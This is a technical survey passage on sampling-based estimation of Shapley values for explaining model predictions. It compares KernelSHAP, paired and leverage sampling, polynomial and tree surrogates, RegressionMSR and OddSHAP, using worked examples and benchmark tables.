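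Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, which proved the first accuracy guarantees for KernelSHAP at a finite number of masks. For the unbiased type of estimator, the sufficient number of masks grows with the size of the whole output above the starting level. For the regression, it grows only with what the best additive surrogate misses, plus a minimum that increases slightly faster than $d$ and ensures that the masks determine the coefficients reliably. A user can't calculate either number beforehand, because both depend on outputs that haven't been computed yet.

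In their experiments on eight tabular data sets with up to 101 features, regression tended to be more accurate than the unbiased type. Subtracting an equal share of the total for each kept feature improved the unbiased type, as it does in the loan example. Regression takes more computation after the model has run, because the work per mask grows with $d^2$ instead of $d$. This mattered in their largest test, on images with 3,072 features, but for most explanations, running the model takes more computation than the steps that follow.

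### Regression against random orders

To support KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee compared its sample efficiency with that of other methods in 2017. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. They tracked a single feature's attribution as the number of model evaluations grew, repeating the estimate 200 times at each step. KernelSHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method. LIME's values could differ substantially from the Shapley values.

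The test was small, and it favoured KernelSHAP in two ways. Lundberg and Lee fitted the regression with a form of Lasso, which assumes that most attributions are zero, as they were for the tree that ignored 97 features. They also ran Shapley sampling separately for each feature, so getting one marginal contribution for each of 100 features required 200 evaluations. With a single order shared by all the features, it would have needed only 101.

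The regression's advantage over permutation sampling with shared orders is less certain. In the loan example, each order requires two new subsets, so $m$ subsets are enough for $m/2$ orders, and the squared error summed over the features is $900/m$ for both methods. The errors are distributed differently across the features, however. Permutation sampling always gives age exactly zero, while KernelSHAP's estimate for age has a standard error of $12/\sqrt m$, or 1.2 points with 100 masks, because regression on a sample of masks doesn't guarantee a zero estimate for a feature that never matters.

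Mayer and Wüthrich generalized this advantage by proving that a single order gives the correct total for any group of features that doesn't interact with the others. KernelSHAP lacks this property. In one of their tests, two of five features interacted only with each other, and one order and its reverse gave the exact attributions for both. With 100 random masks and their complements, KernelSHAP gave the first of these features −0.859 instead of the correct −0.815.

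They also compared the two methods on a function of ten features, again evaluating each order with its reverse and each mask with its complement. Permutation sampling had a clearly smaller error per draw, but by their count each draw required 20 evaluations of $v$, compared with two for KernelSHAP. After they adjusted for this difference, KernelSHAP was more accurate.

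## Which feature subsets to sample

The version of KernelSHAP described so far draws feature subsets independently, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. Choosing the subsets better can reduce the error severalfold with the same number of model evaluations. Most of the gain comes from evaluating each subset together with its complement. Avoiding repeated subsets helps mainly when there are few features, and changing how often each subset size is sampled helps mainly when there are many.

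### Pairing each subset with its complement

In the loan example, adding the features in the order income, savings, age gives income 20 points, savings 40 and age 0. The reverse order gives income 50, savings 10 and age 0. Averaging just these two of the six possible orders gives 35, 25 and 0, which are exactly the Shapley values.

The reason is the 30-point interaction between income and savings. Whichever of the two is added second gets all 30 points. Reversing the order makes the other one second, so each gets 15 on average, which is its share under the Shapley value. The same is true for any two features and any starting order. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values whenever no three or more features interact. With 20 features, that takes 40 evaluations of $v$ instead of about a million.

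The reverse order produces the complements of the subsets in the original order. In the example, the first order produces income alone and income with savings, while the reverse order produces age alone and savings with age. The same idea works for regression, where the method evaluates each mask it draws and also its complement, which swaps the zeros and ones. Covert and Lee proposed this for KernelSHAP and called it paired sampling.

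In the previous section, a sample of only two subsets, income alone and savings alone, led KernelSHAP to give 30 points to age. Adding the two complements gives a total squared error of

$$(\phi_1-20)^2 + (\phi_1-50)^2 + (\phi_2-10)^2 + (\phi_2-40)^2.$$

This is smallest at 35 for income and 25 for savings, and the constraint leaves zero for age. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that, in general, if no three or more features interact, paired KernelSHAP is exact as soon as the regression has full rank, meaning that the sampled masks determine a unique solution. That takes at least $d-1$ pairs.

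With interactions among three or more features, the result is no longer exact. Suppose the model adds 30 points only when income, savings and age are all present. Each feature should get 10. Averaging one order and its reverse gives 15 to the first feature, 15 to the last and nothing to the one in the middle.

Pairing still helps with real models, which have interactions of many sizes. Covert and Lee found that paired KernelSHAP needed about nine times fewer evaluations than the unpaired version, on average over four data sets.

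### What the complements cancel

For several years, nobody could fully explain why pairing worked so well. The explanation starts by splitting the value function into two parts. With $S^c$ for the complement of $S$,

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}.$$

The two parts add up to $v(S)$. Replacing a subset with its complement reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. In the loan example, they are:

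| Features kept | $v(S)$ | $v(S^c)$ | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 70 | −30 | 40 |
| income | 30 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| savings | 20 | 30 | −5 | 25 |
| age | 10 | 70 | −30 | 40 |

The other four subsets are the complements of these. The odd part equals $-30 + 35z_1 + 25z_2$ on every subset, so it is exactly additive and its coefficients are the Shapley values. The even part contains the whole interaction between income and savings.

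*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler et al., 2026) shows that the Shapley values of any value function depend only on its odd part. A short proof compares each order in which the features can arrive with its reverse. If feature $i$ arrives when the subset $S$ is present, then in the reverse order it arrives after all the features that originally followed it, completing the complement of $S$. For an even function, a subset and its complement have the same value, so the changes at $i$'s arrival in the two orders are equal in size and opposite in sign. Since every order has a reverse, these changes cancel, and the even part's Shapley values are all zero.

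Unpaired KernelSHAP still has to average out the even part by sampling. Let $a$ be the surrogate's error on the odd part of $v(S)$ and $b$ its error on the even part. The total error is $a+b$ on the subset and $-a+b$ on its complement, so the pair contributes

$$(a+b)^2 + (-a+b)^2 = 2a^2 + 2b^2$$

to the squared loss. The product $ab$ has dropped out, so the regression fits the two parts separately. A linear surrogate that matches $v$ on the empty and full subsets has a constant even part (40 in the example), which leaves nothing to adjust there. The even part of $v$ therefore can't affect the attributions at all.

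This also explains why interactions between two features do no harm. The term $z_1z_2$ is 1 only when both features are present, and its odd part is

$$\frac{z_1z_2 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)}{2} = \frac{z_1+z_2-1}{2},$$

which is additive and gives each feature half. The odd part of $z_1z_2z_3$ still contains products, so a linear surrogate can't fit it exactly.

Fumagalli and colleagues had already proved a related result in *PolySHAP* that holds for every value function. Paired KernelSHAP gives the same attributions as a paired regression with an extra term for each pair of features, if there are enough masks to fit those terms. With 20 features, the larger regression has 210 coefficients and KernelSHAP's has 20. The later paper extended this to higher even orders. For example, under pairing, adding all the four-feature terms to a regression that already includes every term of up to three features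 doesn't change the attributions. Both papers also use these results to build new estimators with richer surrogates.

### When pairing doesn't help

Pairing removes the error from the even part, but $m$ evaluations then provide only $m/2$ independent draws to average out the error from the odd part. With many masks, pairing reduces KernelSHAP's error if the surrogate's suitably averaged squared error is larger on the even part than on the odd part.

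That condition is often easy to meet. In the example where 30 points require all three features, the surrogate's error is 5 points on the odd part and 15 on the even part. Pairing cuts the squared error, summed over the features, from $1{,}500/m$ to $300/m$. In the worst case, the surrogate has no error on the even part, and pairing doubles the squared error. With three features, this happens if the output depends only on whether the number of kept features is odd or even.

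Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, derived the exact condition under which pairing helps unbiased KernelSHAP. Pairing always helps if the model's outputs never change sign, as with probabilities. In their experiments, it could make the estimates worse when outputs could have either sign. In the loan example, pairing reduces the unbiased version's squared error from $6{,}950/m$ to $2{,}500/m$. The estimates still aren't exact, because the unbiased version doesn't correct for chance imbalances in how often each feature appears.

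Two other proofs are limited. Covert and Lee compared the methods at the same number of evaluations, but their guarantee covers only unbiased KernelSHAP and requires a condition on $v$. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that pairing never increases the large-sample variance of ordinary KernelSHAP, but they compared $n$ masks with $n$ pairs of masks, which take twice as many evaluations.

### Avoiding repeated subsets

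The Iris data set has four features and therefore only 16 feature subsets, so 16 evaluations are enough to compute exact Shapley values. Musco and Witter gave KernelSHAP 40 random draws on Iris and still measured an average squared error of 3% of the attributions' total squared size. KernelSHAP had drawn some subsets several times and could miss others.

Repeats are common with ten features too. The 20 subsets of size 1 or 9 together receive 39% of KernelSHAP's draws, and a sample of 1,000 independent draws contains only about 410 of the 1,022 subsets that are neither empty nor full. Storing the model's outputs avoids running it twice on the same subset, but a subset drawn three times still counts three times in the fit, which adds random error.

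Sampling without replacement fixes both problems, and the SHAP library uses a version of it. If the budget is large enough for a given subset size, the library evaluates every subset of that size once. With ten features and 100 masks, KernelSHAP's probabilities would assign about 20 draws each to sizes 1 and 9, which have only ten subsets each. Evaluating each of those 20 subsets once leaves 80 masks for the sizes in between. Fumagalli and colleagues used the same rule in their *PolySHAP* experiments and called it the "border trick".

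The regression has to account for subsets' different chances of being included. Subsets from a fully evaluated size keep their kernel weight. A randomly drawn subset also represents others of its size, so its kernel weight is divided by its probability of inclusion. If the sample includes 10% of the subsets of size 5, for example, each sampled subset gets ten times its kernel weight. As the budget approaches $2^d$, these corrections disappear and the regression returns the exact Shapley values.

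### Sampling by leverage

Drawing masks in proportion to the Shapley kernel is convenient, but a method can also use other probabilities, as long as it divides each mask's kernel weight by its sampling probability.

Musco and Witter call KernelSHAP's choice heuristic and base theirs on leverage scores, a standard tool in regression. The leverage of a row in an ordinary regression is the amount by which the fitted value for that row would change if its own output rose by 1. With a leverage of 1, the row alone determines its fitted value, so leaving it out loses information that no other row supplies. A leverage near zero means that other rows supply almost the same information. If the rows $a_z$ form the matrix $A$, then

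$$\ell_z = a_z\,(A^{\top}A)^{+}\,a_z^{\top},$$

where $^{+}$ denotes a pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that also exists when a matrix has no ordinary one.

Computing this directly would require all $2^d-2$ rows, but for the Shapley regression there is a short formula. It takes four steps to derive:

1. Remove the constraint. The attributions must sum to a fixed total, so only the differences between them are free. Subtracting $s/d$ from each entry of a mask of size $s$ keeps just the information about those differences. The weighted row is then $a_z = \sqrt{w(s)}\,\bigl(z-\tfrac{s}{d}\mathbf 1\bigr)$, with $w(s) = 1/\bigl[\binom{d}{s}s(d-s)\bigr]$. This is the Shapley kernel without its constant factor $d-1$.
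2. Find the length of the row. The squared length of $z-\tfrac{s}{d}\mathbf 1$ is $s(d-s)/d$.
3. Combine all the rows. The regression treats every feature alike, and the matrix $A^{\top}A$ works out to $P/d$, where $P$ subtracts the average from a list of numbers. The pseudo-inverse is $dP$.
4. Put the pieces together:

$$\ell_z = w(s)\cdot d\cdot\frac{s(d-s)}{d} = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}}.$$

A subset's leverage is therefore one divided by the number of subsets of its size, so the leverages of all subsets of a given size sum to 1. The method samples by leverage by drawing a size uniformly from 1 to $d-1$ and then drawing a random subset of that size.

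With ten features, KernelSHAP draws a subset of size 1 with probability 0.196 and one of size 5 with probability 0.071, while leverage sampling draws each of the nine sizes with probability 0.111. The probabilities differ because leverage sampling also accounts for the length of each mask's row. A mid-sized mask has a lower weight but a longer row, so it affects the coefficients more than you would expect from its weight alone. The gap widens with more features. With 100 features, sizes 1 and 99 make up 20% of KernelSHAP's draws but only 2% of leverage sampling's.

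Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, adds pairing and sampling without replacement. It gives every subset size the same quota, up to the number of subsets available. With ten features and a budget of 100 evaluations, it evaluates the empty and full subsets, all 20 subsets of sizes 1 and 9, and about 11 of each size in between.

### What the guarantee covers

Musco and Witter proved that, for a fixed probability of failure, Leverage SHAP needs on the order of

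$$d\log d + \frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

evaluations to come within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the best possible loss:

$$L(\hat\phi) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,L(\phi).$$

Here $L$ is the weighted squared error of the linear surrogate over all subsets except the empty and full ones, and $\phi$ contains the exact Shapley values. The first term in the budget ensures that the masks determine the coefficients reliably. The second term grows as the permitted excess loss shrinks. It is also inversely proportional to the permitted probability of failure, so reducing that probability from 10% to 1% makes the term ten times larger. The proof assumes independent draws, while the published code fixes the number of subsets per size. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds for the code but have not proved it.

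The guarantee bounds the surrogate's loss, and a user wants to know the error in the attributions. For this regression, the conversion is simple:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2 = d\,\bigl[L(\hat\phi)-L(\phi)\bigr] \le d\,\varepsilon\,L(\phi).$$

In the loan example, $L(\phi)$ is 150, so the squared error is at most $450\varepsilon$. With the same number of masks, this limit would be $1{,}800\varepsilon$ if the interaction between income and savings were worth 60 points instead of 30, and zero if there were no interaction. The limit on attribution error therefore depends on the model as well as on $\varepsilon$, which the number of masks controls.

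Musco and Witter express this dependence with $\gamma$, the ratio of the loss that remains after the best additive fit to the part that the fit explains. The squared error is at most $\varepsilon\gamma$ times the sum of the squared attributions. On four data sets with 4 to 12 features, the median $\gamma$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. When they constructed value functions with a larger $\gamma$, the errors of KernelSHAP, the SHAP library's version of it, and Leverage SHAP all rose.

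For leverage sampling without pairing, $\varepsilon$ averages about $(d-1)/m$ when there are many masks, which is roughly 0.1 for $m = 10d$. Given the median $\gamma$ on the data sets with 8, 10 and 12 features, the relative squared errors should be around 0.03 to 0.04. Musco and Witter measured 0.012, 0.033 and 0.043 without pairing.

No sampling method can guarantee, for every model and with a reasonable amount of computation, that each attribution is within, say, 10% of its correct value. Musco and Witter compare a value function that is zero everywhere with one that is nonzero on a single unknown subset. The Shapley values are all zero in the first case but not in the second, and telling the two apart can require checking every subset.

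### The test on eight data sets

Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight data sets from the SHAP library, using tree ensembles because a specialised algorithm can compute their exact Shapley values. The table gives the average relative squared error over 100 runs with $m = 10d$, in thousandths. A value of 10 means the sum of the squared errors is 1% of the sum of the squared attributions. From left to right, the third to sixth columns add one change at a time, and the sixth is Leverage SHAP. The last column is the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, which uses pairing and its own version of sampling without replacement.

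| Data set | Features | KernelSHAP | With pairing | And leverage sampling | And no repeats | SHAP library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 30.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 59.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| Adult | 12 | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| Correlated | 60 | 47.1 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Independent | 60 | 26.9 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| NHANES | 79 | 54.2 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
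| Communities | 101 | 118.0 | 25.7 | 13.6 | 13.9 | 23.1 |

The eighth data set is Iris, where $10d$ exceeds the number of subsets, so the library and Leverage SHAP are both exact apart from rounding.

Pairing helps by far the most, reducing the squared error by a factor of 4 to 44. Leverage sampling reduces it by a further 38–47% on the four data sets with at least 60 features, but by only 4% on Diabetes. Avoiding repeats helps on the three smaller data sets but makes little difference on the others, where random draws rarely repeat.

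Across budgets from $5d$ to $160d$, excluding cases where both methods were exact, Leverage SHAP had on average half the squared error of the library's version. Doubling the number of masks would normally reduce the error by about as much. On the larger data sets, most of this advantage seems to come from the leverage scores, since paired KernelSHAP and the library perform about equally well there. On the smaller ones, the library does worse than simple paired KernelSHAP, even though the library avoids repeats. Part of Leverage SHAP's lead there must therefore come from other differences in how the two programs sample and weight the masks.

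The test also adds to the comparison between regression and random orders. The library's permutation method, which pairs each order with its reverse, had a lower average error than the library's KernelSHAP on California and NHANES, but a 2–27% higher one on the other five data sets in the table. Leverage SHAP had a lower average error than the permutation method on all of them.

All of these tests used exact values of $v$. When Musco and Witter added random noise to the outputs, as using a small background sample might, Leverage SHAP was still the most accurate of the three regression methods at low and moderate noise levels. At the highest levels, the noise caused most of the error, and the library's version was sometimes slightly more accurate.

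### Why the best distributions differ

In 2025, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues gave guarantees that also cover KernelSHAP with its original sampling probabilities. They proposed a compromise between those probabilities and leverage sampling, the geometric mean of the two distributions, which makes the probability of drawing a subset of size $s$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$. With ten features, the probability is 0.151 for size 1 and 0.090 for size 5. Li and colleagues proved that this distribution is the unique optimum for unbiased KernelSHAP under their criterion, which seems to contradict the case for leverage sampling.

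The two results answer different questions about the same formula. Let $q_s$ be the probability of drawing size $s$. For KernelSHAP with many independent masks, the squared error summed over the features is approximately

$$\frac{d}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{d-1}\frac{R_s}{q_s\,s(d-s)},$$

where $R_s$ is the surrogate's average squared miss on subsets of size $s$. For the unbiased version, $R_s$ is the average squared output instead, and the formula has a further term that doesn't depend on $q_s$. In both cases, the best probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{R_s/(s(d-s))}$, but nobody knows $R_s$ before running the model.

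Li and colleagues assume only that the outputs stay within a fixed limit, however many features there are. In the worst case, the outputs reach that limit at every size, so $R_s$ is constant and the optimum is $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$. Musco and Witter compare the error with the surrogate's total loss, which is the sum of $R_s/(s(d-s))$ over all sizes. If all sizes are equally likely to be drawn, the error is the same multiple of that loss wherever the misses occur. Any other distribution draws some size less often, and does worse if all the misses occur at that size. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues constructed a value function for which leverage sampling beats their compromise. Li and colleagues point out that this function's largest value grows with the number of features, which violates their assumption of a fixed limit.

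The compromise has a theoretical advantage of a factor of $\log d$, which is small in practice. If $R_s$ is constant, KernelSHAP's probabilities and leverage sampling each need more masks than the optimum, by 4% with ten features, 26% with 100 and 61% with 1,000.

The surrogate matches the model on the empty and full subsets, so its errors are likely to be largest at sizes in between. If $R_s$ is proportional to $s(d-s)$, leverage sampling is optimal, and KernelSHAP's probabilities would give 1.6 times the squared error of leverage sampling with 60 features, 1.7 times with 79 and 1.8 times with 101. In the eight-data-set test, the measured ratios between the two paired versions were 1.6 and 1.7 for the data sets with 60 features, 1.7 for NHANES (79 features) and 1.9 for Communities (101 features). These are close to the predicted ratios, but all the models were tree ensembles of the same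 kind, and others may behave differently.

The number of evaluations sufficient for Li and colleagues' guarantee depends only weakly on the probability of failure. Reducing that probability from 10% to 1% increases the number by only about 77%. But the number is still very large. For 20 features and outputs between 0 and 1, the guarantee requires about 182,000 evaluations, or about a sixth of all subsets, to keep the square root of the summed squared errors below 0.1 with 95% probability.

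Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, uses part of the budget for pilot samples instead of choosing a distribution in advance. It fits a first surrogate to these samples, estimates where the surrogate's prediction errors are largest, and draws the remaining subsets accordingly. In their experiments, EASE had a lower error than existing estimators at the same budget. Part of that gain comes from the surrogate, which can also change the subset sizes at which the largest prediction errors occur.

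## Fitting richer surrogates to the same samples

A method can also reduce sampling error by fitting a richer surrogate to the evaluations it already has. KernelSHAP's linear surrogate can't represent interactions. Paired sampling removes the error that interactions between two features would cause, but interactions among three or more still add error. A surrogate with interaction terms can account for much of what the linear one misses.

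The user never sees this richer surrogate, only its Shapley values. Because Shapley values are additive, any surrogate $h$ splits the problem into two parts:

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(h) + \phi_i(v-h)$$

If $h$ is a polynomial or a set of decision trees, a program can calculate $\phi_i(h)$ exactly without running the explained model again, so only the second part depends on sampling. Liu and colleagues showed that, with enough masks, the squared error for any surrogate is the variance of its weighted misses divided by $m$.

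In LIME, by contrast, changing the surrogate changes the explanation, because LIME reports the surrogate's coefficients. In the loan example, with each feature kept half the time, adding an interaction term lowers income's coefficient from 35 to 20. Income's Shapley value is 35 with either surrogate, so a better fit can only bring the estimate closer to 35.

### Polynomial surrogates

PolySHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, keeps KernelSHAP's weights and constraints but adds products of features to the surrogate:

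$$h(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i z_i + \sum_{T} \alpha_T \prod_{j\in T} z_j$$

Each $T$ is a group of two or more features, and its product equals 1 only when the mask keeps the whole group. After the fit, each feature gets its own coefficient plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to:

$$\phi_i = \alpha_i + \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\alpha_T}{|T|}$$

The loan model has coefficients of 20 for income, 10 for savings and 30 for the two together. The symmetry condition requires an equal split of the 30, so income gets 20 + 30/2 = 35 and savings gets 10 + 30/2 = 25.

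Suppose the sample contains only three subsets: income alone, savings alone and age alone. They raise the score by 20, 10 and 0 points, and the total to divide is 60. KernelSHAP's best linear fit spreads the missing 30 points evenly, which gives 30, 20 and 10. With a term for income and savings together, the polynomial assigns the 30 points to that term and returns the exact values, 35, 25 and 0.

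The polynomial needs the right term to do this. If its only interaction term were for income and age, fitting it to the same three subsets would give 35 for income, 10 for savings and 15 for age. But this error disappears with more samples. When the polynomial with the wrong term is fitted to all six subsets between the empty and the full one, its coefficients are 27.5 for income, 25 for savings, −7.5 for age and 15 for income and age together. Splitting the 15 points equally between income and age gives 35, 25 and 0 again.

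Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this holds for any model and any choice of interaction terms, as long as the surrogate also has a term for each single feature. The Shapley values of $v$ are the coefficients of its best-fitting linear surrogate. Linear surrogates are a special case of polynomials, so a linear surrogate can't fit any part of $v$ that the best polynomial misses. The best linear fit to the polynomial is therefore also the best linear fit to $v$.

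Under paired sampling, adding terms for pairs of features makes no difference, so PolySHAP helps only once it includes terms for groups of three. But a full third-order polynomial has 1,350 terms for 20 features and 36,050 for 60.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 models and data sets, with 30 predictions each. On a real-estate data set with 15 features, adding all terms up to the third order reduced the mean squared error of paired KernelSHAP from $5.2\times10^{-5}$ to $2.7\times10^{-8}$. The interactions in the explained model, a random forest, were evidently simple enough for a cubic polynomial. For a DistilBERT language model that rated 14-word excerpts of film reviews, the error fell only from $1.0\times10^{-4}$ to $7.5\times10^{-5}$. Using only half of the third-order terms lowered it further, to $5.3\times10^{-5}$.

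### Surrogates made of decision trees

Most of the possible interaction terms are close to zero in practice, and decision trees can find the others. Each split in a tree fitted to masks separates the masks that keep a certain feature from those that don't. A tree that splits on income first and then on savings within each branch can give savings a different effect depending on whether income is present. Gradient boosting adds up many such trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it.

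Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, used boosted trees to explain language models, whose inputs can have hundreds of words. They found that large interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that if three words interact strongly, the pairs among them usually do too. This suits trees, which choose one split at a time and so build up a large interaction from smaller ones. For the same reason, a tree can miss an interaction between features that have no effect on their own.

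ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits trees to the outputs and converts the trees into a list of interactions, from which a formula gives the Shapley values. About 200 of the interactions reproduced the model's outputs as well as the full list did. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions, which used around 20,000 for an input with 100 features. On four data sets, its surrogates also predicted the outputs for new masks better than a linear surrogate fitted with Lasso. The trees kept improving as the budget grew, even after the linear surrogate had stopped.

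### The bias of a wrong surrogate

A tree surrogate's Shapley values can be wrong even with unlimited samples. Suppose the surrogate for the loan model is a single tree with one split, on income. Fitted to all eight subsets, the tree predicts 50 when income is present and 15 when income is missing. Its Shapley values are 35 for income and zero for savings. The correct value for savings is 25, and sampling more masks would not fix the error. PolySHAP's weights and constraints prevent this problem, but ordinary tree fitting does not guarantee correct values.

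Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, remove the bias by estimating the part that the surrogate missed. Their method, RegressionMSR, returns

$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(h) + \bar\phi_i(v-h),$$

where $\bar\phi_i$ is the same estimate that unbiased KernelSHAP would produce, but computed from the surrogate's misses instead of the model's outputs. In the example, the one-split tree misses by 5 points when income is absent and by 20 when it is present, too high without savings and too low with them. The Shapley values of these misses are 0 for income, 25 for savings and 0 for age. Adding them to the tree's values gives 35, 25 and 0.

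Unbiased KernelSHAP is inaccurate when outputs are large, but here it is applied to the tree's errors, which are 5 or 20 points, instead of outputs of up to 70. A better tree would leave even less for KernelSHAP to estimate.

Boosted trees nearly reproduce the outputs they were trained on, so their errors are much smaller on those masks than on new ones. Correcting the trees with the same masks used to fit them therefore makes the correction too small. To avoid this, RegressionMSR divides the masks into ten parts, fits the trees to nine, computes the correction from the tenth, and repeats this so that each part is used once for the correction. The average of the ten results is unbiased. Using all the masks for both steps was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but the error was typically 1.8 times as large. With a linear surrogate, this faster version is exactly Leverage SHAP.

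Witter and colleagues compared the methods on eight data sets with 40 evaluations per feature. On average, the squared error of RegressionMSR with trees was 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, 6.5 times lower than that of KernelSHAP and 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling. RegressionMSR with trees had the lowest error on every data set except the real-estate one, where Leverage SHAP had the lowest.

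The explained models for the larger data sets were random forests, which should be easy to imitate with a tree surrogate. This can explain only part of the improvement, because trees also reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of 31 on the Adult census data, where the explained model was a neural network.

### OddSHAP

In RegressionMSR, the trees supply most of the final answer. OddSHAP, introduced by Fumagalli and colleagues in 2026, uses them only to decide which interactions to include in a regression. It has two stages:

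1. Draw paired masks, fit boosted trees to the outputs and list the interactions the trees contain. Keep the largest ones that can affect the Shapley values.
2. Fit a weighted regression with a term for each single feature and each selected interaction, under KernelSHAP's constraints, and compute the Shapley values of the result.

Only the odd part of $v$, the part that changes sign when a subset is replaced by its complement, affects the Shapley values. The products in PolySHAP mix odd and even parts, so OddSHAP uses different terms. The term $\chi_T$ for a group $T$ is +1 if the mask keeps an even number of the group's features and −1 if it keeps an odd number. For a group of odd size, switching to the complement always reverses the sign, and for a group of even size it never does. OddSHAP can therefore leave out every group of even size. If $\beta_T$ is the coefficient of $\chi_T$, the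 Shapley values are

$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

A model might add 30 points only when income, savings and age are all present. Its odd part then has four terms, one for each feature and one for the group of three, each with a coefficient of −3.75. Each feature gets 7.5 points from its own term and 2.5 from the group's term, which add up to the correct Shapley value of 10.

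OddSHAP allows one term for every ten evaluations. With 30 features and 2,281 evaluations, it fits 30 single-feature terms and 199 interactions. The interactions are chosen from 4,060 groups of three features and many more groups of five or larger. If the trees fail to detect an interaction, the estimate becomes noisier but still converges to the exact Shapley values as the masks come to cover all $2^d$ subsets.

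### The 2026 benchmark

Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP on 30 predictions from each of eight models, using roughly 100 evaluations per feature. Two of the models were neural networks: DistilBERT with 14 words and a vision transformer (ViT) with 16 image patches. The other six were boosted trees trained on tabular datasets, two of which (IL60 and CG60) were synthetic. The table gives the mean squared error in millionths. Errors are comparable only within a row because the models' outputs have different units.

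| Data set | Features | Permutation | Leverage SHAP | PolySHAP, third order | FFD-RD | Trees alone | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 620 | 77 | 80 | 1,600 | 360 | 31 | 46 |
| Real estate | 15 | 5,300 | 340 | 0.32 | 1.8 | 33 | 13 | 0.51 |
| ViT | 16 | 120 | 35 | 38 | 530 | 46 | 10 | 13 |
| Cancer | 30 | 110 | 32 | 40 | 0.64 | 420 | 300 | 4.2 |
| IL60 | 60 | 130 | 26 | – | – | 49 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
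| CG60 | 60 | 140 | 25 | – | – | 290 | 76 | 6.2 |
| NHANES | 79 | 3,500 | 620 | – | – | 700 | 240 | 58 |
| Crime | 101 | 2,700,000 | 750,000 | – | – | 5,300,000 | 560,000 | 130,000 |
| Average rank | | 5.62 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5.75 | 5.00 | 2.62 | 1.50 |

On the cancer data, the error falls from $1.1\times10^{-4}$ with permutation sampling to $3.2\times10^{-5}$ with Leverage SHAP and $4.2\times10^{-6}$ with OddSHAP. Leverage SHAP would need roughly seven or eight times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP there. The benchmark also included four methods not shown in the table, with average ranks between 6.75 and 9.12.

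OddSHAP ranked first on the four data sets with at least 60 features and second on the other four. RegressionMSR was best on both neural networks, by a modest margin. Third-order PolySHAP was best on the real-estate data, where a cubic polynomial again fitted almost perfectly.

FFD-RD performed best on the cancer data. It evaluates a fixed list of subsets, whose length grows with $d^2$, and assumes that interactions involve at most four features. When Fumagalli and colleagues measured the interactions directly, they found that this assumption nearly held for the tree models but not for the neural networks, where FFD-RD did worse than permutation sampling.

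The "Trees alone" column shows how much bias an uncorrected surrogate can leave. RegressionMSR corrected the same kind of trees, which reduced the error by a factor of about twelve on DistilBERT and nine on Crime. On the cancer data, the trees alone did worse than permutation sampling, and the correction helped only a little. OddSHAP was still accurate there, although it used the same kind of trees to select the terms of its regression.

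Witter and colleagues found RegressionMSR about three times as accurate as Leverage SHAP on breast-cancer data, but in this benchmark it was about one-ninth as accurate. The two studies differed in the models explained, the tree software and the budgets, so a ranking of methods on one data set may not carry over to another model trained on the same data.

### When a richer surrogate does worse

A regression needs several masks for each term. With too few, the extra terms fit chance patterns in the sample. Fumagalli and colleagues varied the number of terms in OddSHAP while keeping the number of masks at 10,000. With about 1,000 terms, the error was at least six times lower than Leverage SHAP's on every data set, and 62 times lower on the cancer data. With 5,000 terms, or two masks per term, accuracy got worse again.

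The same shortage probably explains PolySHAP's result on the cancer data in the table. A full third-order polynomial with 30 features has 4,525 terms, about twice the number of evaluations, and PolySHAP did slightly worse than Leverage SHAP. On DistilBERT, it had about three evaluations per term and did no better. It also had about three per term on the real-estate data, but the polynomial described the model so well that the part it missed could cause little error.

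Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect with EASE, their method that learns where to sample. They tested it with a nearly linear surrogate and with a richer one in which each feature's effect varied with the number of features kept. The richer surrogate generally did better with 40 features, but the nearly linear one overtook it as the number of features rose to 80 and 160 and the budget per feature shrank.

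A simple surrogate can also give the most accurate attributions if the method chooses its samples and fits the surrogate specifically to reduce attribution error. Liu and colleagues tested the simpler version of EASE on six attribution problems, four of which were explanations of single predictions. It had the lowest error over most budgets up to 200 evaluations per feature. Its advantage was clear for a vision transformer and smaller on three tabular datasets, where RegressionMSR came closest. The OddSHAP benchmark did not include EASE.

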